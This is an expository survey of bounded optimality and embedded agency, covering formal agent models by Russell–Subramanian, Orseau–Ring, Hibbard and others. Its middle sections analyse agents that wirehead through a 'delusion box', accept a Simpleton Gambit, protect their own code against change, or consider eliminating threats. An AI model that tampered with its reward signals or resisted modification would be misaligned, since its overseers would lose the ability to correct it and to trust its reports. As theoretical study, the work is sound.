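Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a small change to the hardware can change the winner. Computer scientists face a similar difficulty when they compare algorithms. They usually ignore constant factors in running time, so that a slightly faster chip does not change which sorting method counts as optimal. Russell and Subramanian allow the same slack in *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program l meets this standard if there are constants k and n₀ such that

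V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

Here n measures the complexity of an environment, and V* is a program's lowest value in any environment of that complexity. The machine kM is M made k times faster or given k times as much memory. In other words, once the environments are complex enough, l on kM does at least as well as any program on M. A second version uses expected value instead of the worst case.

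If the three programs in the deadline example are the only ones available, the thorough one meets the expected-value version with k = 3, because it then earns 10 and no program earns more than 6.8 on the original machine. The quick program fails because it earns only 6 at any speed.

This slack also lets one program handle many kinds of deadline. Russell and Subramanian build such a *universal* program by running in sequence the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in some small unit of time. To match a program designed for a deadline at time T, the universal program must finish the first stage designed for a deadline of at least T. That stage takes less than 2T, and all the earlier stages together take less time than it does, so the total is below 4T. So if every stage is exactly optimal, a machine four times as fast is enough. The universal program also needs a signal that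 the deadline has arrived, or a target quality at which to stop.

In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds, the best sequence on the original machine has an expected value of 0.25. On the faster machine, the universal program has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, so its expected value is about 0.55. Running the 7-second procedure immediately on the same machine would yield about 0.58, so the universal program loses little by not being designed for this deadline.

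The definition doesn't limit the size of k, although Russell and Subramanian say an enormous k would make the result unattractive. AIXItl's slowdown is also a constant once its limit on program length is fixed, but that constant is far too large for faster hardware to make up.

### Finding a good program

Bounded optimality defines the best program but doesn't provide a general way to find it. Russell and Subramanian expected to rely heavily on learning for that. For simple deadline problems, they proved a bound that applies when a learning method finds procedures within ε of the best for their running times and estimates their quality to within δ. With high probability, the sequence built from those procedures then falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ. They doubted that strict bounded optimality would be achievable for much richer classes of program.

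Russell and Subramanian also suspected, without proof, that programs designed to find the right action eventually would be poor starting points. Experiments by Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, partly support this. They trained a small language model to play Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger, and measured time by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it generated. If the model had not chosen an action when the game updated, the game applied a null action, much as Russell and Subramanian's machine does. As the time between updates shrank from 400 tokens to 50, a model trained in games that waited for it lost at least 97% of its reward, while one trained in games that did not wait lost 18% on the kinds of task it had practised.

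The best training schedule, however, gave the program plenty of time at first and gradually reduced it. In Snake at 50 tokens per update, this schedule achieved a reward of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for training at full speed from the start. A program that has learned to act well with plenty of time can therefore be a useful starting point if further training adapts it to shorter deadlines.

Another approach is to do the slow thinking before the program has to act. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections in paused games, and write instructions for Jev to follow. Two rounds of this raised Jev's average score from 13.51 to 24.19, with no help from the slower model during play. GPT-6.1-sol acted as a designer, improving the program Jev would run by using time that Jev didn't have.

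### Adding a universal distribution

Russell and Subramanian leave the choice of environments to the designer, who can include every computable world and favour the simpler ones. This combines the breadth of the Legg–Hutter score with a limit on computation. The Legg–Hutter score itself ignores computation time, so in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed giving each agent a fixed time budget, and preferably letting the environment continue while the agent thinks. They rejected dividing reward by the resources used, because an agent that acted at random but extremely fast could then get a high score.

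Orseau and Ring use the idea to define an optimal agent. They replace M with a reference machine that gives the agent t̃ computation steps per round and l̃ bits of memory, which must hold both its code and its working data. They also let the agent rewrite itself. In each round, the current program πₜ receives the last observation and outputs an action aₜ and the program πₜ₊₁ that will run in the next round. If πₜ exceeds its limits, the machine substitutes default values. The new program may be an exact copy of πₜ, a copy with the latest observation written into it, or a quite different program, but it must fit within the same limits.

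The best starting program is

π* = arg max(π₁) V(π₁, empty history)

where π₁ ranges over all programs within the limits. If h is the history before round t, the value of a program is

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(aₜ, πₜ₊₁ | oₜ₋₁) · Σ ρ(oₜ | h aₜ) · [γₜ u(h aₜ oₜ) + V(πₜ₊₁, h aₜ oₜ)]

The first sum averages over the pairs that the program might output, and the second over the observations oₜ that might follow. The square brackets contain the utility u of the history so far, multiplied by the weight γₜ for that moment, plus the value of continuing with the successor. ρ is a universal distribution over environments, and the designers can add any relevant knowledge they have to it. A program's value therefore depends on both how well it acts and how good its chosen successors are.

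Self-modification is useful when memory is limited. A warehouse robot might begin with code for exploring the building, then replace most of that code with a route table once it has learned where the shelves are. Russell and Subramanian had already suggested that a learning agent with too little memory for one lasting program would have to keep rewriting itself as its program became obsolete.

No program can compute the values in this definition, because they depend on the universal distribution ρ. But the solution π* is an ordinary program of at most l̃ bits that runs for at most t̃ steps per round, so the difficulty falls entirely on the designer, who has to find it. Similarly, in Kolmogorov complexity, every string has a shortest program, which runs like any other, but no general method can find it. Unlike the programs inside AIXItl, π* needs no proof about how well it will perform.

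### Choosing programs, with the machine left outside

A designer must judge whole programs, and this can change which behaviour counts as best. Russell and Subramanian give an example from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the game is repeated for a known number of rounds, players with unlimited reasoning power will defect in every round. Abraham Neyman showed that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

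Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, applies the idea to agents that can use part of their limited work capacity to prepare for later tasks. The paper compares complete plans from the same starting point, counting the work of deciding what to build as well as the work of building it. Suppose a lookup table takes 100 units of work to build and 1 unit per task to maintain, and saves 6 units per task. If nothing else matters, building it reduces total work when there are more than 20 tasks. An agent that considered only the current task would never build it. Sunehag also emphasises that the analyst has to choose the system's boundary, since something like a software library could count as part of the agent or as an outside resource.

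In Russell and Subramanian's definition, that boundary runs around the machine, which the environment can't alter. Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agent is similarly protected, since it can replace its own code but the environment can't. It also gets t̃ steps and l̃ bits in every round, regardless of what happened earlier. They call such agents immortal.

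## Agents whose code and memory the world can change

In four papers from 2011 and 2012, Orseau and Ring gradually removed the protection that makes an agent immortal. They let the environment read the agent's code, then rewrite it, then rewrite the agent's memory, and finally rewrite everything at once. An outside device with unlimited computing power still runs the agent, so the problems below come from the environment's access, not from limited computing time.

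### A reward for self-damage

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) starts with an agent much like AIXI that can modify its own code, in an environment that can read the code but not change it. Read access allows the reward to depend on which program the agent is running, whereas AIXI's environments can respond only to the agent's actions.

The paper uses this access to pose a problem called the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a version in which an agent can get more reward than it could in any other way by turning itself into a program that only ever takes one default action. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.6 a round for fetching parcels, and the environment offers to give it 1 a round forever if it changes its code to "stand still". If the robot accepts, its owner gets no more parcels, whether or not the offer is genuine.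 If a false offer would leave the robot with no reward, accepting maximises expected reward whenever the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine.

Ring and Orseau call an agent *mortal* if it can change its code so that it can no longer optimise its utility function. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues take the idea of a readable agent further, with environments that can simulate the agent and base their outputs on what it would do in hypothetical situations. To do well, an agent usually has to pay attention to whatever those outputs depend on, which here includes its own behaviour.

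### The delusion box

In the second 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau first let the agent tamper with its inputs by putting a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's sensors. In each round, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs that program on whatever the world sends back and passes the result to the agent. The box stands for any way a real agent could tamper with its inputs, such as a robot rewiring the scanner that counts its parcels.

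The paper compares four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different utility and horizon functions.

The reward-seeking agent adds up its rewards over a fixed number of future rounds. Once it is confident enough that the box exists, it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 every time. Let P be the probability it gives to having a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per round. Leaving it alone gives at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if every world without a box gives full reward. So the agent uses the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds if r̄ is 0.5, and may use it at lower values of P.

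The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each round of delay halves that utility. If the box can produce convincing observations in 3 rounds and the real task takes 10, the box is the better choice once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128. A longer real task lowers this threshold, so the agent needs less evidence of a box before it cheats.

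The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. Because a complicated world will often surprise it, the agent does better with a box that shows it only zeros, which it can predict every time. Once it thinks it more likely than not that such a box exists, it uses the box to block out the world and predicts zeros.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some future round. It learns nothing from a box that shows whatever the agent tells it to, because every world with a box would produce the same observations, so it has a reason to keep looking at the real world. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows which world it is in, and they expect similar behavior from an agent that is still learning.

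They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, since it is the only one of the four that does what its designers intended. Such an agent would not help the warehouse company much, because it would fetch parcels only when doing so taught it something. The goal-seeking agent cheats because its goal refers only to observations. A goal about the parcels themselves might not have this flaw.

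### When the world can rewrite the code

So far the agents lose nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, and add a *survival agent* for comparison. Its utility is 1 in each round where its code is still the original, and 0 otherwise.

Even this agent can permanently stop exploring, as AIXI did with the right lever. Once it assigns a high enough probability to action 0 deleting its code for a round, it never takes that action again, even if the danger has passed.

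The reward-seeking agent can behave just like the survival agent. In the paper's simplified case, the environment can either leave the agent's code alone or replace it with a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box to report 0. The intact agent sets the box to report 1. Its reward is therefore 1 when its code is intact and 0 otherwise, which matches the survival agent's utility. The two agents also have the same horizon, so the same behaviour is best for both, and even a robot installed to fetch parcels would protect the memory that holds its code.

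This argument covers only agents that already know their environment and have just two possible programs. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the same of learning agents in the long run, but they don't prove it.

The reward-seeking agent only has to fake one number, so it can leave the rest of its input alone and watch for danger. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace everything they see, which leaves them blind to threats. A goal-seeking agent might look for safety before turning to the box, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. If the real task is dangerous, it may use the box instead of doing the task. A prediction-seeking agent has to accept some wrong predictions whenever it checks on the world.

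The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it couldn't choose informative actions if it became a simpleton. But survival alone doesn't achieve its goal, since an agent can stay intact for years without learning anything.

### Counterfeit memories

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring considered the opposite case, in which the environment can rewrite the agent's memory but not its code. The agent can sometimes detect a change, because the altered memory may contain an action that its policy would not have chosen at that point.

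An environment can alter an agent's memory without leaving any recorded action that contradicts the agent's policy. Suppose it behaves normally for ten rounds, then erases the last five and changes the final observation that remains. The agent has not yet acted on the changed observation, so every action in the record still matches its policy. If the environment keeps doing this, then after 1,000 rounds the agent remembers about 500 and has no sign that anything is missing.

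An agent with a trustworthy watch could detect missing rounds, but an environment can also write a false history of the right length. In a world that always shows 0, or one that always shows 1, the prediction-seeking agent soon stops making errors, and from then on a program can calculate what it will do. An environment can therefore work out the complete history the agent would have had in each of these worlds, and swap one for the other every round. Both histories have the right length and contain only actions the agent would have taken. The same method works on the reward-seeking agent, because in some environments it stops exploring and its behaviour becomes computable.

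Encryption is not a general solution, because the agent's memory is in the environment, and in some environments the agent cannot write to its memory.

The knowledge-seeking agent does better. Orseau and Ring argue that a forger can make only finitely many changes to its memory without leaving an inconsistency, because making more would require predicting its actions. If its next action were always predictable, two worlds could differ only in how they respond to actions it never takes, and it would never learn which one it was in. That would contradict an earlier proof that it eventually learns its environment. They admit a gap in this argument, because a forger might be able to transform the existing history into another consistent one without predicting any actions.

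An agent designed with tampering in mind faces a different difficulty because it knows only its present memory and not how many rounds have passed. To plan, it has to simulate itself one round later, when it will be equally unsure of its past, and this repeats without end. Orseau and Ring stop this regress by considering every sequence of actions the agent could have taken. For each possible world, they then add up the weights of the rounds in which it would produce the present memory, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the memory has a probability of 1 in a world that always produces it and 1/8 in a world that produces it only in the third round. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities.

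### Why acting at random can help

An environment that controls an agent's memory can also exploit the fact that a deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same state. Orseau and Ring construct a trap that works as follows:

1. In the first round, the environment gives no reward and sets the agent's memory to a fixed state, m.
2. In the second round, it notes which action the agent takes in state m. It gives no reward and sets the memory to m again.
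3. From the third round on, it gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one it noted. If the agent repeats that action, it gets 0 and its memory goes back to m.

A deterministic agent repeats the action in round three, because its memory is the same as in round two. It then returns to m and repeats it again, so it earns 0 forever. An agent that ignores its memory and picks actions at random will often pick a different action and get the reward.

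Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average reward as 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of available actions, and Hibbard (2015) repeats the figure in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. But the environment they define rewards every action except one, so the average is 1 − 1/|A|. The two figures are equal when there are two actions, but with ten actions the random agent earns an average of 0.9, not 0.1. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, which only requires the random agent to do better by some fixed amount.

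The trap works only if the agent has to rely entirely on its memory. A deterministic agent could act differently in the third round if it had a clock that the environment couldn't alter. Hibbard thinks it is more realistic to give the agent a small secure memory alongside a larger vulnerable one. The secure part could hold the keys for authentication codes, which would show whether anyone had altered the rest. The agent would then have a reason to protect the secure part, whatever its goal.

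Hibbard also compares the result to matching pennies, a game in which two players choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player with enough computing power to predict a deterministic opponent wins every time, but nobody can win more than half the time on average against a player who chooses at random. In Hibbard's simulations, each player stored what it had learned about the other in tables that grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. More frequent random choices made the contest stable.

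### The space-embedded agent

Orseau and Ring combine these kinds of access in the *space-embedded agent*, whose code and memory both lie in the environment. The self-modifying agent in the previous section chose its own successor, but a space-embedded agent can only propose one, and the environment determines which program runs next.

In round t, the current policy πₜ produces a compound action aₜ, made up of an ordinary action a′ₜ and a proposed next policy π′ₜ₊₁. The environment returns a compound observation oₜ, made up of an ordinary observation o′ₜ and the actual next policy πₜ₊₁. If h is the history before round t, the value of πₜ is

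V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(aₜ | o′ₜ₋₁) · Σ ρ(oₜ | h aₜ) · [γₜ u(h aₜ oₜ) + V(πₜ₊₁, h aₜ oₜ)]

This formula differs from the one for the self-modifying agent only in that πₜ₊₁ is now part of oₜ, so the designer's distribution ρ determines how likely each successor is. The best starting program is still the one with the highest value.

Suppose a robot can earn 80 points an hour for ten hours, or 800 in total. It could instead spend the first hour going to a bay where a technician installs a program that earns 100 points an hour, and finish with 900. The formula gives the starting program a value of 900 because it includes the value of the program the technician installs. AIXI can't represent this choice because its formula is based on the assumption that AIXI will make all its future decisions itself. Orseau and Ring say the same of AIXItl and of Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites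 itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. A special protocol could let outsiders propose new code to a Gödel machine, but the machine would adopt only code it could verify.

The formula uses only the compound action aₜ, never a′ₜ or π′ₜ₊₁ separately, so the agent and the environment don't need separate symbols for actions and observations. For example, a robot's whole state might be eight bits, of which two control the motor, three hold the camera image and three hold the rule for choosing the next state. The robot proposes eight new bits. The environment reads the motor bits, turns the wheels, writes a new image into the camera bits and returns all eight. Here the action is a part of the proposed state that the environment reads, and the observation is a part of the returned state that the environment has written. If a forklift crushes the robot, the environment might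 return eight zeros.

The formula can therefore refer only to policies. If π′ₜ now stands for the whole proposed state, and h for the record of actual and proposed states up to and including πₜ, it becomes

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(π′ₜ) · Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h π′ₜ) · [γₜ u(h π′ₜ πₜ₊₁) + V(πₜ₊₁, h π′ₜ πₜ₊₁)]

The agent proposes π′ₜ and the environment returns πₜ₊₁. A device outside the environment still computes each proposal. The next step in Orseau and Ring's theory is to have the environment compute the proposals as well.

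### A world that pays every agent except one

Once the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can be *asymptotically as good* as every other agent in every environment. This would mean that, in the long run, its average reward never stays below another agent's by a fixed amount. Orseau and Ring give the reason in a sentence, and the full argument is short:

1. Choose any agent and call its starting code π.
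2. Build an environment that contains a copy of π and compares it with the code of whichever agent starts there.
3. If the codes match, the environment gives a reward of 0 in every round, whatever the agent does or becomes later. If they differ, it gives 1 in every round.
4. In this environment, π averages 0 and every other agent averages 1, so the gap never closes.
5. The same construction works for any choice of π, so every agent has an environment in which all the others do better.

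In this environment the agent loses because of its code, whereas in the heaven-and-hell example it loses because of the action it chooses. A second program could behave exactly like π and still earn full reward if its code contained one extra instruction that did nothing. Acting at random doesn't help either, because the environment checks the code and doesn't need to predict actions. This makes it harder to escape than the memory trap. AIQI meets Kim and Lee's guarantee only trivially in the environment that singles it out, because no reward is available to it there.

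The result rules out a perfect agent for all worlds, but it matters less to a designer. An environment that singles out π must contain a description of π, so its weight under the universal prior is roughly 2^−K(π), which is negligible for a program that can't be compressed below 1,000 bits. The designer should worry only if something in the real world treats programs differently because of their code, as antivirus software does.

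### Why a separated agent leaves its own code alone

Hibbard proves that a separated agent with enough resources will not choose to modify itself. In each round, the agent π* chooses both an action and the policy that will run next, and picks the pair with the highest expected utility. The proof has three premises:

- The environment has access to the agent only through actions and observations.
- The agent has enough resources to calculate the values exactly.
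- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so it stays the same if there is a tie.

The value of running a policy π after history h is the utility of h plus the discounted value of what follows:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, h a′)

Here a′ and π′ are the action and next policy that π chooses. The value after an action a is an average over the possible observations:

v(π, h a) = Σ ρ(o | h a) · v(π, h a o)

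Suppose π* would gain by switching to another policy, π₂, while taking action a. Then running π₂ after that action must have a higher value than keeping π*. Both values are averages over the same observations with the same probabilities, so π₂ must be worth more than π* after at least one observation. The utility of the history up to that point and the discount factor are the same for both, so π₂ must then choose a better pair of action and next policy than π* would. This is a contradiction, because π* always chooses the best pair available. Switching therefore gains nothing, since π* can make any good choice itself later.

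The proof relies on π* judging its successors by its current utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) identifies this as one of two conditions that together make the option to self-modify harmless. The other is that the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself when it calculates value. Hibbard's agent meets both.

Embedding removes the first premise. If the environment can read the agent's code, the probability of the next observation may depend on the agent's installed policy as well as its action. The two averages then no longer use the same probabilities, so the comparison between π₂ and π* fails. This is how the Simpleton Gambit can make self-modification worthwhile. The robot could stand still without changing its code, but it would get no reward, because the reward depends on the code itself.

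If the environment can also write to the agent, a decision to keep π* may have no effect, because the environment can return a different program in the next round. The second premise fails for a different reason in real machines, which may have to replace their code because they run short of memory. Hibbard's conclusion fails if the environment can read or write the agent's code, even when the agent has unlimited computation, as a space-embedded agent does.

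## Agents computed by the world they act in

A space-embedded agent still has an advantage over any real machine, because an outside device runs its code to the end, however long that takes, and delivers the result before the world changes. Orseau and Ring remove this advantage by making the environment compute the agent too. They call this *space-time embedding*.

Orseau described the idea in plain words in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. The designer chooses the initial bits in a block of memory on some computer or robot in a realistic environment, looking for the setting that leads to the best expected future by some measure of utility. Everything else, including the processor that reads those bits, belongs to the environment.

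In Orseau and Ring's model, the rules that govern the rest of the world also carry out the agent's computation, as the laws of physics do for a robot's processor. Running the agent and the environment on the same computer would not be enough to achieve this. A games console may compute both a fantasy world and the player's opponent, but if nothing in the fantasy world can affect the opponent's code, the opponent is still a separated agent.

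### From two half-steps to one

Each round in the space-embedded formula has two halves. The outside device first runs the current state πₜ and produces a proposal π′ₜ. The environment then returns the actual next state πₜ₊₁. With h for the record up to and including πₜ, the formula was

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(π′ₜ) · Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h π′ₜ) · [γₜ u(h π′ₜ πₜ₊₁) + V(πₜ₊₁, h π′ₜ πₜ₊₁)]

The probability πₜ(π′ₜ) comes from the outside device. Orseau and Ring replace it with ρ′(π′ₜ | h), the probability that the environment will produce that proposal, given everything that has happened so far:

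V(h) = Σ ρ′(π′ₜ | h) · Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h π′ₜ) · [γₜ u(h π′ₜ πₜ₊₁) + V(h π′ₜ πₜ₊₁)]

V no longer needs πₜ as a separate input, because πₜ is the last entry in h.

Under space embedding, a robot whose code works out "turn left" always proposes turning left. With this substitution, its battery may run flat during the calculation, or a faulty memory chip may change the answer, and ρ′ gives the probability of each outcome. Two programs that would calculate the same answers on a perfect machine can therefore have different values, because one may need more power or more time.

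Since both halves now belong to the environment, there is no reason to keep them apart. Multiplying their probabilities gives a single distribution, ρ″, over pairs of proposal and next state:

V(h) = Σ ρ″(π′ₜ πₜ₊₁ | h) · [γₜ u(h π′ₜ πₜ₊₁) + V(h π′ₜ πₜ₊₁)]

For example, if the robot's computer produces a particular proposal with probability 0.9, and the environment then carries it out with probability 0.8, the probability that both happen is 0.72.

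The last step is a change of names. Orseau and Ring treat each pair as one state, call it πₜ, and write ρ for ρ″. The record is then simply a sequence of states, and the value becomes

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The best starting program is

π* = arg max(π₁ of at most l bits) V(π₁)

The symbol πₜ stands for the agent's whole state at time t, including its code and memory. ρ gives the probability of each possible next state, given all the states so far. It therefore has to account for everything from the speed of the processor to the chance that a technician replaces the code. The framework offers no method for calculating ρ. The utility function u now applies to the sequence of states so far, and γ weights each moment as before. The formula contains no separate actions, observations or rewards, and the only maximisation left is the designer's choice of π₁.

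The recursively defined value is an ordinary average, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, write as the expected total of γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) over all moments. Their total includes the starting moment, whereas Orseau and Ring's formula begins with the moment after it. The difference matters only if the candidate programs differ in utility before anything has happened.

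### A limit on length but not on time

Orseau and Ring's earlier self-modifying agent had a fixed number of computation steps and a fixed amount of memory in each round. The only such limit on the space-time-embedded agent is that its first program can be at most l bits long.

That limit is necessary because the best first program might otherwise be infinitely long. Before the agent has learned anything, a longer program could always store useful responses to a few more possible worlds. The limit leaves only 2^(l+1) − 1 candidates, so at least one must have the highest value. Orseau and Ring take l to be the largest number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write. Hibbard adds that a finite environment would make the limit unnecessary.

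Later programs need no length limit because the environment determines how long they are. For example, a robot might fill a new disk with maps or lose half its memory in a fire, and ρ gives the probability of each.

The environment also determines how much computation the agent gets. If a program takes a minute to plan a robot's route around an approaching forklift, the forklift hits the robot, so the program has a low value even though no rule penalizes slowness. Late answers also lose value in bounded optimality, but the machine's speed is fixed. A space-time-embedded agent may be able to change its machine's speed by moving to a cooler room or having someone fit a faster chip.

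*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game that shows why the physical effects of computation matter. An agent faces a box that holds ten prizes but normally releases only one. The agent can crack the box open and take all ten, but this requires a long calculation (reversing a hash, a function designed to be hard to undo). The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Taking one prize earns a reward of 1, and overheating earns nothing.

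The environment in the Legg–Hutter score receives only the agent's actions, so it cannot respond to the heat the agent produces in choosing them. In the space-time-embedded formula, ρ also describes that heat. A program that tries to reverse the hash while it runs has a value of 0, and one that takes a single prize has a value of 1. If the designers knew the hash in advance, they could reverse it in their own laboratory and store the answer in the program, which would then collect all ten prizes while staying cool.

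### A tape and a patch of cells

Orseau and Ring offer two ways to picture the agent. In one, the environment is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes according to fixed rules. The machine has several tapes, one of which initially holds the agent's program. It uses this tape like any other working memory, with no special interface for the agent and no need to stop and wait for the agent's answer. The agent's tape is part of the environment's internal state, and a world with several agents can have several such tapes.

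Their other picture uses the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on an endless grid of cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. This one rule, applied to every cell, produces patterns that hold their shape, others called gliders that travel across the grid, and even working computers.

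The agent starts as a square patch of l cells, and the designer chooses which of them are live. The cells outside the patch may be in any arrangement. Orseau and Ring suppose that a pattern inside the patch is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise, so the best initial patch is the one whose heart is expected to survive the most steps. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart. They suggest that if the patch is large enough, the agent may need to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways.

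The Game of Life involves no chance, so the probabilities in ρ come from the designer's ignorance of the surrounding cells. This ignorance matters more with each step, because influences can travel one cell per step. The state of a 10-by-10 patch three steps from now depends on 156 cells outside the patch, and its state a hundred steps from now depends on 44,000.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) develop a similar model. Their environments can simulate any computation and follow the same local rule everywhere, as in the Game of Life. An agent is a finite region of such an environment, with some cells for its internal state and others for its inputs and outputs. They prove that, because its internal state is finite, the agent can never produce certain sequences of inputs and outputs. This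 limit follows from the agent being a finite part of a larger world, so the model needs no separate constraint to impose it.

They also propose a goal that suits such an agent. *Interactivity* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity of that behaviour given the agent's past behaviour. It is high when the future behaviour is complex but predictable from the past. In the version they use for learning, an agent that stops learning is no longer optimal, however large it is. Orseau and Ring's definition doesn't guarantee this, because a fixed program may be best for the designer's utility function.

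### Keeping a heart alive

To see how the formula ranks programs, suppose a designer has two patches to choose from, and a heart never returns once a glider has destroyed it. The idle program does nothing, and its heart survives each step with probability 0.8. The shield-builder rearranges its cells to form a barrier, which leaves its heart more exposed at first. Its heart survives the first step with probability 0.7 and each later step with probability 0.95.

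If only the next three steps count, and count equally, γ is 1/3 for each. The designer works backwards from the last step. For the idle program, an intact heart before that step is worth 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.267. Before the second step it is worth 0.8 × (1/3 + 0.267) = 0.48, and at the start it is worth 0.8 × (1/3 + 0.48) = 0.651. The same calculation for the shield-builder gives 0.317, then 0.618, then 0.666, so the designer should choose the shield-builder.

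Each value is also the average of the probabilities that the heart is intact after each step. For the idle program, these probabilities are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. The table gives the values for other horizons and for an idle program in a safer world.

| Idle program's chance per step | Steps that count | Idle program | Shield-builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.720 | 0.683 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.651 | 0.666 |
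| 0.9 | 3 | 0.813 | 0.666 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 0.516 | 0.524 |

Over two steps, the shield isn't useful for long enough to justify the risk of building it. If the idle program's chance is 0.9 per step, the idle program is better unless the designer counts at least 13 steps. Over three steps, raising that chance from 0.80 to 0.81 is enough to put the idle program ahead. The best design therefore depends on both γ and ρ, and a very small error in ρ can change which design is best.

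The idle program's success also raises doubt about whether the formula defines intelligence, as Orseau and Ring present it. A program that does nothing can be the best one if the world is safe enough or the horizon short enough. Orseau accepts something close to this in the MIRI interview, where he says that the framework also covers stones, which ignore their inputs and always give the same output. V measures how well a starting program serves the designer's purpose in the world described by ρ, so it measures intelligence only to the extent that the purpose requires intelligence in that world.

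### Where the agent ends

Like the route table in the warehouse, neither program in the example needs to represent its utility function or the number of steps that count. Under space-time embedding, u does not even have to depend on what the agent perceives or on the contents of the memory where the agent began.

After the first step, πₜ need not refer to the original block of memory. Orseau and Ring suggest reading it as a window onto whichever part of the environment the designer wants to evaluate, which can be the whole environment even though π₁ has only l bits. In the Game of Life, u could count all the live cells on the grid. In the warehouse, u could depend on where the parcels are, so a robot would gain nothing by fooling its own scanner.

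The boundary between the agent and the environment can also blur or disappear once they interact. The heart might drift away from its original cells, as a glider does, while other patterns move into the patch. Fallenstein and Soares give the more practical example of a self-improving AI that spreads over many computers until no single thing is the agent. Soares notes that the Legg–Hutter score is undefined where nobody can divide the world cleanly into agent and environment, or their exchanges into inputs and outputs. V is still defined there, because it needs a clear boundary only at the start, around the bits that the designer writes.

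In Lewandowski and colleagues' model, by contrast, the agent stays in a fixed set of cells. They prove that if its input cells include everything outside its internal state that can affect that state, the agent can be accurately described in the usual way, as a policy with a memory that receives partial information about an environment and acts on it. So an agent can be part of the world and still have well-defined inputs. But the proof doesn't establish whether the cells inside the boundary still contain an agent. In the Game of Life, for example, a patch keeps changing according to its own cells and those around it even after a glider has destroyed everything useful in it.

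Orseau and Ring admit that their framework, which gives up the boundary between agent and environment, may be a step backward from bounded optimality for narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks). Without explicit actions and observations, they say, it is harder to reason about what an agent does. Orseau replies that people who find the framework too difficult to use should blame the real world.

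A separated agent can predict that a falling anvil will destroy its sensors and limbs, provided that its "brain" is outside the environment. Orseau considers this simpler model fairly safe to use as long as nothing can break, age, drug, heat or otherwise disturb that brain. He doubts that this condition will hold for advanced AI systems, because he expects people to make an enormous number of attempts to break into them and modify their code.

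### Ranking programs without solving self-reference

When an embedded agent tries to predict the effects of its actions, the calculation uses time and energy, which changes the world the agent is trying to predict. A complete prediction would also have to include the agent making it, but according to MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, an agent can't hold a complete model of itself.

Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by ranking programs according to their results. The top-ranked program may contain a detailed model of itself, a rough one or none, depending on what works best in its environment. The shield-builder, for example, can protect its heart without a model of itself.

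Fallenstein and Soares show that the problem returns when an agent has to choose its own successor. They argue that Orseau and Ring's formula describes such an agent's aim as well as a human designer's, since both are deciding which program should run next. In their model, an agent has a safe default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if the component supplies a formal proof that the alternative has at least as much expected utility as the default. One possible suggestion is to become a new version that works in the same way.

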